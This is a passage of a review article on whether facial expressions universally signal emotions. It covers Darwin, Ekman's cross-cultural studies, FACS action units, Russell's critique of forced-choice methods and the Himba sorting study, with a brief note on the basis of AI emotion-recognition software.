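# Facial expressions, the dispute over universal emotions, and AI emotion recognition

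## The claim that faces show emotions, and the theories that dispute it

Facial expressions of emotion are movements of the face, such as smiles and scowls, that people take as signs of what someone feels. Writers since Aristotle have treated the face as a guide to the mind. The modern scientific version of this idea holds that a few emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, each have their own expression, which people in every society make and understand. Charles Darwin laid the groundwork for this view in 1872, and the American psychologist Paul Ekman built a research programme on it about a century later. Critics have disputed it for nearly as long, and they now have rival theories of what an emotion is.

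An emotion recognition system is software that assigns emotional states to people from their face, voice, body or physiology. Such software can work only if the signals it measures vary with emotion in a regular way, and vendors have sometimes treated that as settled. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the evidence by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), quotes Microsoft's statement that the emotions its Emotion API detected "are understood to be cross-culturally and universally communicated" by particular expressions.

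### What "universal expressions" can mean

In a survey of emotion researchers that Ekman published in 2016, 88 per cent agreed that there is compelling evidence for universals in "any aspect of emotion". Irish (2025) cites this figure in *The Universality of Emotion* but adds that researchers disagree fiercely over the details. Much of that disagreement arises because people use the word "universality" for different claims.

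Someone who calls the scowl a universal expression of anger may mean that angry people scowl, or may make the much stronger claim that people scowl when angry and rarely at other times. The claim may extend to every society, including those with little exposure to Western films and schooling. It may also be that anyone, anywhere, who sees a scowl will read anger in it, which is a claim about onlookers rather than the angry person.

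One of these claims can be true while another is false. People might scowl whenever they are angry but also whenever they thread a needle. Observers on every continent might agree that a scowl stands for anger even if most angry people do something else with their faces, just as people recognize a heart symbol that doesn't look like a real heart. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue that a habit of treating expressions as direct readouts of feeling leads researchers to mix up what faces people make, how accurately others infer the feeling behind a face, and how others react to its appearance whatever the person feels. A production study records how faces move when people are in an emotional state. A recognition study records what observers infer from a face, usually a photograph of someone posing, so it can't show by itself what angry people do with their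 faces.

Barrett and colleagues name four criteria that a scowl would have to meet before anyone could call it the expression of anger.

Reliability is how often people scowl when they are angry, written P(scowl | anger), the probability of a scowl given that the person is angry. The review uses a convention from the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner, in which a rate of 70 to 90 per cent is strong support, 40 to 69 per cent moderate and 20 to 39 per cent weak. Beating chance is a less demanding standard, and the chance rate depends on the experiment. It is 50 per cent in a study of two emotions and two faces, and 2 per cent where observers judge 51 different faces. Someone who scowls out of habit throughout an experiment will score perfectly on anger, but that score is no evidence that the scowls express anger.

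Specificity, the extent to which people scowl only when angry, matters as much as how often angry people scowl. If people also scowl when they are confused, have indigestion or want to make a rival back off, specificity is low, however often they scowl in anger.

A finding generalises if it recurs with other methods, outside the laboratory and in other populations. Evidence from infants, people blind from birth and members of small-scale (non-industrial) societies is especially important because these groups have had less chance to learn the expected expressions by sight or from Western media.

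Validity is the hardest to establish. Even if people scowled in every episode labelled "anger", this would be weak evidence unless they really were angry, and no instrument can confirm that. Blood pressure may rise, fall or stay level in anger. Barrett and colleagues conclude from statistical summaries of hundreds of experiments that no bodily or neural measure yet separates one emotion from another in a way that other laboratories can repeat. In *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025) interpret that literature more hopefully. They argue that anger as a whole has no single bodily pattern, but that narrower kinds, such as anger in self-defence, do seem to have one. Researchers therefore rely on what participants report, on what onlookers judge, or on their own assumption that a given film clip frightens people. This means that a production study measures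 how well faces agree with another human judgement about the emotion.

The criteria also apply in reverse, to observers. Reliability is then the share of observers who infer anger from a scowl. It is easily mistaken for accuracy, which requires that the person was in fact angry. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* makes the same criticism of the standard collections of expression photographs. Researchers choose the pictures by agreement, so a face that most people call angry is included as an expression of anger. There is little evidence on the separate questions of whether angry people make that face and whether it predicts anything they do next.

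### Action units and the six prototype expressions

To test these claims, researchers need to describe a face without assuming what emotion it shows. The standard method is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978 and revised with a colleague in 2002. They based it largely on the work of the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö. FACS divides visible facial movement into numbered action units, most of which correspond to the contraction of one muscle or a small group of muscles. For example, action unit 4 lowers the brows, and action unit 12 pulls the corners of the lips up into a smile. Coders train for many weeks, then go through video frame by frame, noting which units appear and rating their strength on a five-step scale. Agreement between experts on single units approaches 0.80, where 1 would be perfect.

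A FACS code for a scowl records lowered brows and tight lips, not anger. Separate lists match facial movements to emotions. Basic emotion theorists, whose view comes up below, propose a prototype expression for each emotion, which is a typical set of movements around which real expressions vary. The table gives three versions, all reproduced by Barrett and colleagues: Darwin's verbal descriptions, which later researchers converted into action units; EMFACS, a companion to FACS that translates codes into emotions; and a list that Keltner, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Alan Cowen published in 2019.

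| Emotion | The face in words | Darwin, 1872 | EMFACS | Keltner and others, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Brows down, upper lids up, lips tight | 4+5+24+38 | 4+5+7+23 | 4+5+17+23+24 |
| Disgust | Nose wrinkled or upper lip raised | 10+16+22, with 25 or 26 | 10 | 7+9+19+25+26 |
| Fear | Brows and upper lids up, lips stretched | 1+2+5+20 | 1+2+5, or 5+20 | 1+2+4+5+7+20+25 |
| Happiness | Lip corners up, cheeks raised | 6+12 | 6+12 | 6+7+12+25+26 |
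| Sadness | Inner brows up, lip corners down | 1+15 | 1+4+11+15, or 1+4+15+17 | 1+4+6+15+17 |
| Surprise | Brows and upper lids up, jaw dropped | 1+2+5, with 25 or 26 | 1+2+5+26 | 1+2+5+25+26 |

The unit numbers stand for these facial movements: 1 inner brow raised; 2 outer brow raised; 4 brow lowered; 5 upper lid raised; 6 cheek raised; 7 lids tightened; 9 nose wrinkled; 10 upper lip raised; 11 fold beside the nose deepened; 12 lip corner pulled up; 15 lip corner pulled down; 16 lower lip pulled down; 17 chin raised; 19 tongue shown; 20 lips stretched; 22 lips funnelled; 23 lips tightened; 24 lips pressed together; 25 lips parted; 26 jaw dropped; 38 nostrils widened.

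Four of the six emotions keep a stable core of units across the lists, but the EMFACS code for disgust shares no unit with the one in the 2019 list. Two studies can therefore both test "the expression of disgust" and look for different faces. Fear and surprise overlap so much that one EMFACS version of fear is the surprise face without the dropped jaw. A coder or a program that misses this jaw movement can mistake surprise for fear.

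### Expressions as an inheritance

Darwin published *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* in November 1872, having first planned it as a single chapter of *The Descent of Man*. Louise Barrett (2022) explains in *Introduction to the special collection* that he wrote it to show that even the most human traits derive from animals. He based his argument on three principles. The first was that movements that once served a purpose, such as baring the teeth before a bite, become habits, which the same state of mind still triggers after they stop being useful. The second was that opposite states of mind produce opposite movements. The third was that some reactions, such as trembling, come directly from the nervous system.

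Under each of these principles, an expression may be useless to the person who makes it. This suited Darwin, because useless features that people share with other animals, such as the tailbone, are good evidence of common descent. Nobody can explain them by their present benefits. The idea that expressions are adaptations, which evolution kept because they help, came mostly from later writers, beginning with the psychologist Floyd Allport in 1924.

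Darwin concluded that "all the chief expressions exhibited by man are the same throughout the world". The claim would fail if isolated peoples made different faces, but its weak point was that Darwin stipulated which faces go with which emotions instead of measuring it. He drew on photographs by the French physician Duchenne and drawings by the anatomist Charles Bell, and today's prototypes of emotional expressions come largely from his stipulations.

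The American psychologist Silvan Tomkins revived the idea in 1962. He proposed nine universal emotions, each with an "affect program", an inherited mechanism deep in the brain that, once triggered, sets off a fixed pattern of bodily change, behaviour and facial movement. Ekman and Carroll Izard then looked for evidence across cultures, Ekman most famously in New Guinea. Their work led to basic emotion theory, which holds that a set of evolved emotions each has a characteristic expression that people can recognise across cultures. According to the theory, our ancestors repeatedly met the same few threats and opportunities, and a quick, ready-made response to each gave them an advantage. Theorists still disagree about which emotions belong in the set. Van Heijst and colleagues find a consensus on at least five (happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust), which do not include surprise, one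 of the classic six.

Ekman used display rules to explain why people do not always look the way they feel. These are norms, learned in childhood and different from one culture to the next, about who may show which emotion to whom. When the runner-up in a contest smiles at the winner, on Ekman's account the program for sadness has still run, but the smile hides the expression it produced. Later theorists added other outside influences on the face, and *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* lists several: cultural "accents", deliberate control of emotion, differences in facial muscles, random fluctuation and measurement error.

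Because the theory allows for so many influences on the face, a defender can explain away any missing scowl after the fact. The theory is testable only where researchers say beforehand that display rules should have little effect. People in any culture who feel a strong emotion and have no reason to hide it should show all or most of the prototypical expression. If they mostly do not, basic emotion theory in its original form is wrong.

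By 2015 some of the theory's defenders had given up parts of that form. Keltner and Daniel Cordaro set out a revised version in *Debate*, a written exchange (Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues, 2015). They granted that the full prototypes are less common than early theorists had assumed, and that the link between felt emotion and the predicted muscle movements is weak. They kept the claim that the classic six have distinct facial movements, though these vary with the person and the context. They also relied much less on the face. In their account, an expression unfolds over time and through several channels. Pride requires a head tilted back and an expanded posture as well as a smile. Embarrassment requires a lowered head, averted eyes and a smile that the person is trying to control. Gratitude has no distinct facial or vocal expression, but people can convey it by touch.

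Keltner and Cordaro also dropped the word "basic", because they could not think of any data that would separate basic emotions from non-basic ones. They list about twenty states, and Cowen, with Keltner and others, has since argued for more than twenty expressions that combine face, voice and body. The revision accounts for weak results in studies that film only the face. It also predicts that people will recognise emotions better from face, voice and posture together than from the face alone, and that the surrounding situation will sway them less. Keltner and Cordaro called the second prediction "a safe bet". But twenty emotions and half a dozen channels give researchers many more chances to find a signal somewhere, so evidence for the theory has to come from patterns that researchers named in advance.

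### Displays as social moves, emotions as constructions

Alan Fridlund, who trained in animal behaviour, rejects the premise that faces express emotions. On his behavioural ecology view, a facial display serves to influence a social interaction. A smile may make friendly contact more likely whether or not the person smiling is happy. The view rests on an evolutionary argument that rivals could exploit an animal that automatically revealed its inner state. In *Debate* the moderator, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino, applied the same reasoning to Fridlund's own theory. Animals can lie about their intentions too, and the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs had compared an animal that declares its intentions early in a contest to a card player who shows an opponent his hand. Fridlund's theory can meet that objection only if displays, on average, benefit those who make them.

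Scarantino also argued that if an emotion is partly a readiness to act, as many theorists hold, then a face that expresses anger also signals an intention. Fridlund replied that "emotion" had become elastic enough to fit any theory. Fridlund would not even grant that a smile conveys happiness, because there is no scientific method for confirming whether a person is happy. This is the validity problem again, and Fridlund responds to it by studying the observable effects of displays on other people. Keltner and Cordaro take the middle position that feelings and intentions usually go together.

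One way to test the behavioural ecology view is to keep the emotion constant and vary who else is present. Under this view, facial displays should depend on the audience and on what the person wants from it. If expressions closely matched feelings regardless of who was present, Fridlund would be wrong. Ekman's display rules also allow for some audience effect, so the two theories differ most about people who are alone. Ekman would expect the prototypical expression to appear, since there is nobody to manage appearances for, while Fridlund would expect little display. Even this test is imperfect, because a person alone in a room may be thinking of someone else.

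Constructionists doubt that anger could have a single sign. The psychologist James Russell introduced the modern psychological form of this view in 2003. In his account, a person has a general feeling that varies in pleasantness and arousal, and an emotion arises when the person traces that feeling to a cause and fits it to a category such as anger. Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, which reached its fullest form in 2017, starts from how the brain regulates the body. The brain constantly receives signals from inside the body and from the world, and it uses past experience to interpret them and prepare the next action. When the interpretation draws on a learned concept of anger, the result is an instance of anger. Recent versions of the theory treat pleasantness and arousal as features of the finished experience, whereas earlier versions treated them as what the emotion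 was made from.

In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida illustrate their view of emotion categories with a dandelion, which is food in a salad and a weed in a garden. Which one it is depends on what the person is trying to do, not on anything in the plant. If anger likewise groups events by their purpose, then angry people may scowl, laugh or keep a still face as the situation requires, and none of these is a distortion of the true expression. Constructionists defend the theory partly on grounds of simplicity. Psychologists broadly accept that the brain assembles memories and perceptions from more general ingredients, and constructionists see no reason for emotions to be different.

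Constructionists expect facial expressions to vary within each emotion, but variation alone is weak evidence for their view, since careless measurement produces it too. The variation must also be structured, so that knowing the situation, the person and the culture makes the face predictable. A single facial pattern that appeared in most anger, across societies with quite different emotion concepts, would count heavily against them. Constructionists also give emotion words a large role in how people learn and perceive emotions, but one result counts against this. Van Heijst and colleagues describe an experiment in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand and Germany but none in the United States, and giving them labels as feedback did not help.

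Appraisal theorists hold that an emotion emerges from a person's evaluation of whether an event is new, whether it helps or blocks a goal, and whether anything can be done about it. Some end up with the same short list of emotions as Ekman. Others link individual facial movements to individual appraisals, so a person who meets an obstacle would lower their brow whether they were angry or puzzled. This second view would be wrong if people lowered their brows in anger but not when working on a hard arithmetic problem.

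### Common ground, and what a weak link can still carry

Researchers agree on somewhat more than Barrett and Lida suggest when they write that, after some 150 years, the field agrees that it should study emotions and on little else. Keltner and Cordaro wrote in 2017 that "there is no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of muscle actions and every experience of an emotion, and Barrett and colleagues quote them with approval. All sides accept that context changes what faces people make and how others read them. Barrett's team, among the sharpest critics of the classic view, also says scientists agree that facial movements convey a range of information and matter for social life. Van Heijst and colleagues add that basic emotion theorists and constructionists largely agree that the purpose of emotions is to produce the best response to a situation. They think the two camps are partly explaining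 different things, one the emotional reaction and the other the conscious feeling.

The strict view, that each emotion has one matching face, thus has few defenders among scientists, but it is more widely accepted outside science. Barrett's team asked 23 students and postdoctoral researchers to search Google for "emotional facial expressions", and the most prominent image on all 21 results pages that contained pictures showed the six classic faces.

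Evidence against the strict view is easy to over-read. Suppose that a person scowls in a quarter of angry moments, which is the average that Barrett gave in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019). On the conventional scale that is weak reliability. What an onlooker wants to know, though, is the reverse: how likely anger is, given a scowl. Write r for reliability, s for specificity (here the share of non-angry moments without a scowl) and b for the base rate, the share of all moments in which the person is angry. Then

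P(anger | scowl) = rb / (rb + (1 − s)(1 − b)).

Let r be 0.25 and, for illustration, let s be 0.95 and b be 0.10. A scowl then raises the probability of anger from 10 to 36 per cent, so it carries information, but almost two in three scowls do not come from anger. If the person scowls just as often when not angry, s falls to 0.75, the probability returns to 10 per cent, and the scowl is no evidence of anger. If anger is present only one moment in a hundred, fewer than one scowl in twenty comes from anger, even with s at 0.95. Reliability alone is therefore not enough to work out how likely a scowl is to mean anger, and many studies do not report specificity.

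The sum also counts only scowls as expressions of anger. In the other three-quarters of angry moments, the face may be doing something else that is just as regular for that person in that situation, but a study that counts this way will score them all as misses.

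## Experiments that match faces to a list of emotion words

When Ekman and Izard began gathering evidence in the 1960s, the anthropologist Ray Birdwhistell was arguing that facial movement works like a language, which people learn from their own society. Darwin's evidence for universal expressions was too weak to refute this. He had sent sixteen questions to Englishmen living or travelling in eight parts of the world, and some of the questions were leading. He asked, for example, whether people express astonishment by opening the eyes and mouth wide and raising the eyebrows. In *Facial Expressions*, a chapter reviewing the evidence for universality, Ekman (1999) says that Darwin should have described the face and asked which emotion it showed, or better still used a photograph.

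In the standard experiment that Ekman and Izard each used, participants looked at a photograph of a face and picked one emotion from a short list translated into their language. If every society had its own expressions, people in different countries should have picked different emotions for the same face. Tomkins advised both men on the design without telling either about the other. Ekman (1993) called this an "unwelcome surprise" but thought it helped the science by producing independent replications.

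### The first samples

Ekman's pictures showed actors posing under Tomkins's direction. The hundreds of poses varied in quality, so Ekman's team measured the muscle movements in each and kept those that fitted a configuration they had specified in advance. Izard showed a large set of photographs to American students and kept only those on which the students agreed. High American scores in his experiments therefore mean little, and the real test was whether people in other countries agreed.

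Ekman, Friesen and the film-maker Richard Sorenson published their first results in 1969. They tested people in the United States, Brazil and Japan, and two small groups with less exposure to Western media. *Universality Reconsidered* (Gendron, Crivelli and Barrett, 2018) lists these groups as 32 adults of the Fore people of New Guinea and 15 of the Sadong of Borneo. The table gives the percentage who chose the expected word, as reproduced in the Penn State textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*. Where another word was more popular, the table gives that word instead.

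| Face shown | United States | Brazil | Japan | Fore, answering in Pidgin | Fore, answering in Fore | Sadong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97 | 97 | 87 | 99 | 82 | 92 |
| Fear | 88 | 77 | 71 | 46 | 54 | 40 |
| Disgust or contempt | 82 | 86 | 82 | 29 | 44 | sadness, 26 |
| Anger | 69 | 82 | 63 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| Surprise | 91 | 82 | 87 | 38 | 45 | 36 |
| Sadness | 73 | 82 | 74 | 55 | anger, 56 | 52 |

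In the three industrial countries, most people chose the expected word for every face. Most of the Fore and Sadong did so for the happy face, but far fewer did for the others, and most of the Fore who answered in their own language called the sad face angry. Ekman later wrote that it would be evidence against universality if most people in one culture saw one emotion in a face and most people in another saw a different one. He said that this had never happened among literate countries. The Fore-language group's judgment of the sad face is such a case, though the group was part of a sample of 32. Gendron and colleagues add that these were the more Westernized Fore, who should have found the task easier than their neighbours did.

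A word list worked poorly with people who could not read. Ekman thought few people could keep the list in mind while a translator read it out repeatedly. For their next study, published in 1971, Ekman and Friesen used a method that the psychologist Dashiell had used with young children in 1927. A translator read out a short story, and the participant pointed to the face that fitted it. The participants were 189 adults and 130 children of the South Fore. Most had seen few outsiders or none and, by Ekman's account, they had never seen a photograph, a film or television.

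In the sadness story, someone's child or mother had died. In the fear story, someone was alone in a house without a weapon while a wild pig stood in the doorway. Four of the six stories named the emotion outright. To find suitable themes, Ekman had first shown Fore people the photographs and asked what had happened to produce each expression. This kept the stories within their experience, but it also meant that some of the match between story and face came from how the stories were written.

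Guessing would be correct 33 per cent of the time for adults, who chose among three photographs, and 50 per cent of the time for children, who chose between two. The ranges below cover the results for the different sets of incorrect faces that Ekman and Friesen showed alongside the correct one.

| Story | Adults choosing the expected face (%) | Children choosing the expected face (%) |
|---|---|---|
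| Happiness | 86–100 | 87–100 |
| Anger | 82–87 | 90 |
| Sadness | 69–87 | 76–89 |
| Disgust | 77–89 | 78–95 |
| Surprise | 65–71 | 95–100 |
| Fear, no surprise face on offer | 64–87 | 88–100 |
| Fear, surprise face on offer | 28–52 | not tested |

The adults did well except when they had to pick out a fear face shown beside a surprise face. With surprise and sadness as the alternatives, only 28 per cent of 57 adults picked the fear face for the story of the wild pig, slightly fewer than would be expected from guessing. Adults seem to have had less trouble with the surprise story, for which 71 per cent of 31 picked the surprise face when a fear face was also shown. The prototypical fear and surprise faces share most of their action units, which may explain part of the confusion. Ekman also filmed Fore people posing the face they would make in each story. Americans who watched the films could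 identify the emotions, except that they too failed to tell fear from surprise.

Penn State's chapter treats the children's high scores as further support for an evolved ability. But the children had an easier task, and they never had a surprised face among their choices when they heard the fear story.

The happiness scores are the least informative because happiness was the only clearly pleasant face in the set, so anyone who could tell pleasant from unpleasant would get it right. Some of the other comparisons are better evidence for Ekman. For the anger story, 87 per cent of 31 adults chose the angry face over a fearful one and a sad one. All three are unpleasant, so the Fore evidently saw more in these faces than good or bad feeling. But they may still have been matching the face to an action, since in one version of the anger story the person was about to fight.

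### Agreement across literate countries

Ekman's 1999 chapter pools results from 31 groups in 21 literate countries, ten of them non-Western. Ekman's team and five others ran the tests, in which participants chose from lists of six to ten words. In all 21 countries, a majority chose the expected word for happy, sad and disgusted faces. A majority also did so for surprise in 20 countries, fear in 19 and anger in 18. In the six exceptions, the expected word was still the most common answer. Birdwhistell's theory gives no reason to expect such agreement across Western and non-Western countries.

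A majority is a lenient standard, however, since it treats 51 per cent and 97 per cent alike. In a 1987 study by Ekman and colleagues, people in ten cultures looked at photographs of white adults aged 30 to 40 and chose one of seven emotion words for each. The share who chose the expected word ranged from 60 per cent in Japan to 89 per cent in Italy for disgust, and from 65 per cent in Japan to 91 per cent in Estonia for fear. Participants then saw the photographs again and rated how strongly each of the seven emotions was present. In every culture the expected emotion received the highest rating, which suggests that choosing a single word had not hidden another interpretation that people found more convincing.

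In *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002), Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined the results of studies within and across cultures. They concluded that people everywhere recognise emotions better than chance, but more accurately when the person expressing the emotion is from their own national, ethnic or regional group. This in-group advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, which they measured by shared nationality, physical distance and telephone traffic. Members of majority groups were also worse at judging minorities than minorities were at judging them. Both patterns suggest that people learn part of the skill from exposure. Accuracy across cultures was highest when the people in the pictures had imitated a prescribed expression, and lower when they had posed an emotion in their own way or expressed it spontaneously, so a standardised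 set of faces may make cultures look more alike than they are.

Matsumoto (2002) objected that many of the studies could not show an in-group advantage. If Americans beat Japanese participants at judging American faces, they may know American expressions better, or they may just be better at the task. To separate the two explanations, researchers need both groups to judge both sets of faces, and many studies did not do this. Elfenbein and Ambady had checked whether features of study design changed the size of the advantage and found no sign that they did.

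### Russell's objections

Russell (1994) criticized how these experiments produced their agreement. In *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions*, Russell (2015) restated the argument that the flaws all push scores in the direction the researchers predicted, even if no single flaw is fatal.

One complaint is that the photographs show exaggerated poses without voice, movement or surroundings, and that the researchers discarded the less convincing ones beforehand. According to Russell, agreement "plummets" when people judge spontaneous expressions instead.

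Russell also objected to the short lists. Participants learn from a list that the face shows an emotion and that the emotion is one of these few. Picking "anger" from it is different from looking at a scowl and thinking of anger, so Russell calls the results matching scores instead of recognition scores. The choice of words can also change the answer. In one of Russell's experiments, most people chose "contempt", "disgust" or "frustration" for the same photograph of anger, depending on the list they received. When "frustration" was available alongside "anger", only about one in eight chose "anger". Stories can have a similar effect. *Context Facilitates Performance on a Classic Cross-Cultural Emotion Perception Task* (Hoemann, Crittenden and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people labelled scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled" after hearing stories about those states.

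Participants usually judged all the faces one after another, choosing from the same words each time, so they could work by elimination. Someone who had confidently used "happiness", "sadness" and "anger" had fewer words left for a face whose expression they didn't recognize. Participants also had to pick a word for every face, because the standard list had no "none of these" option.

Finally, Russell thought that beating chance was too easy a test. Nobody believes that people interpret faces at random, and Russell listed eight other ways to explain scores above chance. One is that people recognise only broad feelings, such as whether a face is pleasant. Happiness might be the only pleasant emotion on a list of six, if surprise is counted with the others. A person who could tell only pleasant faces from the rest would get every happy face right and one in five of the others, an average of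 33 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for pure guessing. This person would score well above chance without recognising fear, anger or disgust. But the same ability could not produce the scores of 80 or 90 per cent that are common for several emotions in literate countries.

### The replies, and the "none of these" test

Ekman first answered that if the words on the list had as little to do with the faces as nonsense syllables, participants would have disagreed, both within and between countries. Since they agreed, he concluded that the words must fit the faces to some degree.

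Ekman's second answer was that people also agree when they choose their own words. Izard had tested this in 1971 with participants in Britain, France, Greece and the United States, and two later teams got similar results. Russell's own team had asked Canadians, Greeks and Japanese to describe photographs of the six emotions. By Ekman's count, the most frequent answer was the expected one in 17 of 18 cases; in the other, the Japanese most often called the fear face surprise. Ekman conceded that in two of the earlier reports, including Izard's, the researchers explained little about how they had sorted people's words into categories, which matters a great deal when participants can say anything they like.

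Izard, who also replied in 1994, held that people are born able to perceive emotions in faces or become able to early, before they have the concepts to name them. Russell points to evidence from children that fits poorly with this. A typical young three-year-old uses one word, usually "angry", for the standard faces of fear, anger, sadness and disgust.

Russell also suspected that the researchers or translators had influenced the Fore participants. Ekman replied that Russell was relying on Sorenson, who had been present only in the first year, before the team developed its precautions. The low fear scores give Ekman some support, because a translator hinting at the right answers would presumably have hinted at the fear face too.

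In *The forced-choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions of emotion* (2001), Frank and Stennett added "none of these terms are correct" to the list of emotion words. Participants still agreed on the expected words more often than chance would predict, and they no longer agreed on wrong ones. When they saw a novel expression that fitted none of the words, they chose "none". Adding four more emotion words did not change the pattern. This is good evidence that the classic results do not depend wholly on forcing people to choose an emotion word. It does not show how much of the original agreement came from the list, because the expected word was still on it.

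### Recognising invented emotions

Russell, Nicole Nelson and Marissa DiGirolamo later tested Ekman's argument about nonsense syllables by putting a made-up word, "pax", on the list and a made-up expression among the faces. After matching several standard faces to standard words, both children and adults chose "pax" for the made-up expression. In experiments with 120 children aged two to ten, the children also matched the same face to fear or jealousy when the researchers asked for those emotions. After only two trials, children who could use any label called the face by its new name.

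Ekman's argument is partly right. Elimination works only if participants can already match most of the other words to faces, so it can't explain agreement on a whole list. But it can produce high agreement on one or two emotions, most likely the ones people find hardest. This explanation fits well with Frank and Stennett's study, in which participants rejected an unfamiliar face when they had a way to do so.

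Hoemann and colleagues used invented vocal sounds instead of faces. They chose six emotions that have no single name in English, Mandarin or Hadzane, the language of the Hadza hunter-gatherers of Tanzania. One was *gigil*, a Philippine word for the urge to squeeze something very cute. The researchers made up a short sound for each emotion and coached speakers to produce it. Participants heard a story that ended with the foreign word for the emotion and explained in their own words how the person felt. They then heard two of the sounds and picked the one that fitted. They did this five times in a row for each emotion, following a design that another team had used to argue for universality.

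As a group, the 55 Hadza participants chose the intended sound more often than chance would predict, with statistically significant results for three of the six emotions. Chinese participants beat chance on four emotions and Americans on all six. Before this task, participants had described the same sounds in their own words and agreed little on what the sounds meant.

The speakers imagined the situations in the stories while making the sounds, so the sounds may have carried a meaning that people everywhere can hear. Hoemann and colleagues answer that if a test makes *gigil* look as universal as anger, it cannot tell universal emotions from local ones. That is a serious problem for any study whose main result is a score above chance, but it is less damaging to the best results from New Guinea. Fore adults often passed 80 per cent where guessing gives 33, while the Hadza scored only about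 58 per cent on some of the emotions, including one that reached significance, where guessing gives 50. The Hadza experiment also combined several aids, including the stories, the repetition and the check on understanding, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### Correcting for an overused word

Even with a fair list, a raw percentage can mislead, because it ignores how participants used the word on other faces. The unbiased hit rate corrects for this:

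unbiased hit rate = hits² / (faces of that emotion × uses of that label)

In an example with invented numbers, participants see 100 fear faces and call 80 of them "fear". They also see 100 surprise faces and call 60 of those "fear". Their raw accuracy for fear is 80 per cent. The corrected figure multiplies the share of fear faces they labelled correctly (80 of 100, or 80 per cent) by the share of their "fear" answers that were right (80 of 140, or 57 per cent), which gives about 46 per cent.

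The corrected score should be compared with its own chance level. If the same 140 "fear" answers had been spread over the faces at random, 70 would have landed on fear faces, giving a raw score of 70 per cent and a corrected score of 35 per cent. Participants with a corrected score of 46 per cent could therefore tell the two faces apart only slightly better than chance, which is not apparent from their raw score of 80 per cent.

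The correction also lowers the score for fear among the Fore who answered in Pidgin in 1969. They called 46 per cent of fear faces "fear", but they used the same word for 30 per cent of surprise faces and 22 per cent of angry ones. If the researchers showed each emotion equally often, a "fear" answer was more likely to be wrong than right, and the unbiased hit rate for fear was at most 22 per cent. That is still far above the 3 or 4 per cent expected by chance, so the Fore did connect the word with the face.

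### What a matching task can establish

Matsumoto and Ekman (2004) write that proponents of universality have answered the questions about forced choice, and that there now appears to be agreement that some emotions have a universal expression. Calvo and Nummenmaa (2016) are more cautious, concluding in their review that people reliably distinguish the basic expressions but that prototype faces and forced choice may inflate the effect. The 1994 exchange did produce some agreement that people everywhere can infer at least something about others from their faces, which Russell called minimal universality in *Facial expressions of emotion* (1995).

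Choice-from-array experiments are strong evidence against the idea that facial expressions are as arbitrary as words, since people who share no language match many of the same faces to the same emotions. They can also show where people fail even when given options, as the Fore did with fear and surprise. They cannot establish that anyone would have thought of the emotion unaided. Gendron and others (2014) found that, among the early experiments in small-scale societies, only those that supplied an emotion word or story gave robust support for universality. Like any recognition study, a matching task also does not show what people do with their faces when they are frightened.

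## Experiments that leave the answer open

Darwin also asked an open question when he showed people photographs of posed faces and let them say what each one expressed. Their answers varied widely and gave his theory little support, according to *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2020).

Psychologists now call this free labelling. A participant may answer "angry", "hungry" or "looking at something", whereas with a word list all three might end up as "anger". The drawback is that someone has to decide which answers count as anger. Free sorting avoids that decision, because participants put photographs into piles and the researchers look at which faces end up together. It can show that two groups divide expressions differently, even if they share no vocabulary. In reverse correlation, participants get emotion words, but a computer varies the face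 at random, so an expression that no theorist proposed can turn up. Experiments on context keep the face the same and change the body or scene around it, to test how much the answer depends on the face.

### Sorting faces in Namibia

The Himba are semi-nomadic herders in north-western Namibia. In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) compared 54 Himba from two remote villages with 68 visitors to a science museum in Boston. Each participant received 36 photographs of six African American people posing anger, fear, disgust, sadness, happiness and a neutral face. Half the participants sorted the photographs by feeling, into as many piles as they liked. The other half heard the five emotion words and "neutral" in their own language before sorting, with regular reminders. If faces alone convey these categories, people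 should produce the same six piles without hearing the words.

The researchers counted how often each pair of photographs shared a pile and grouped the faces that were most often together. When sorting without the emotion words, Americans separated smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces but mixed the sad ones with the disgusted ones. The Himba separated smiling, wide-eyed and neutral faces but mixed the scowling, sad and disgusted ones. The two groups differed more when asked what was in their piles. Americans used an average of 4.5 of the expected emotion words each, and the Himba used 0.8. The Himba more often named actions, such as laughing or looking at something.

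Hearing the words helped the Americans, whose piles then matched all six categories. It helped the Himba much less, and they still clearly separated only the smiling and wide-eyed faces. Popular Science's *Facial Expressions Aren’t As Universal As Scientists Have Thought* reported that participants who heard the words sorted the faces almost perfectly, which was not true of the Himba.

The words also had only a modest effect overall. Gendron and colleagues scored how far each pile consisted of a single posed category. The average score was 59 per cent with the words and 54 per cent without them, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). The two cultures differed much more, with Americans averaging 67 per cent and the Himba 50 per cent. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the two groups sort faces differently than it is that emotion words create the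 categories.

The pile of wide-eyed faces is the result that fits basic emotion theory best, since the Himba picked out the fear pose without help. But the set contained no surprised faces, and fear was its most highly aroused expression, so the Himba could have made the same pile by looking for arousal or just for wide eyes.

### A fear face that looks like a threat

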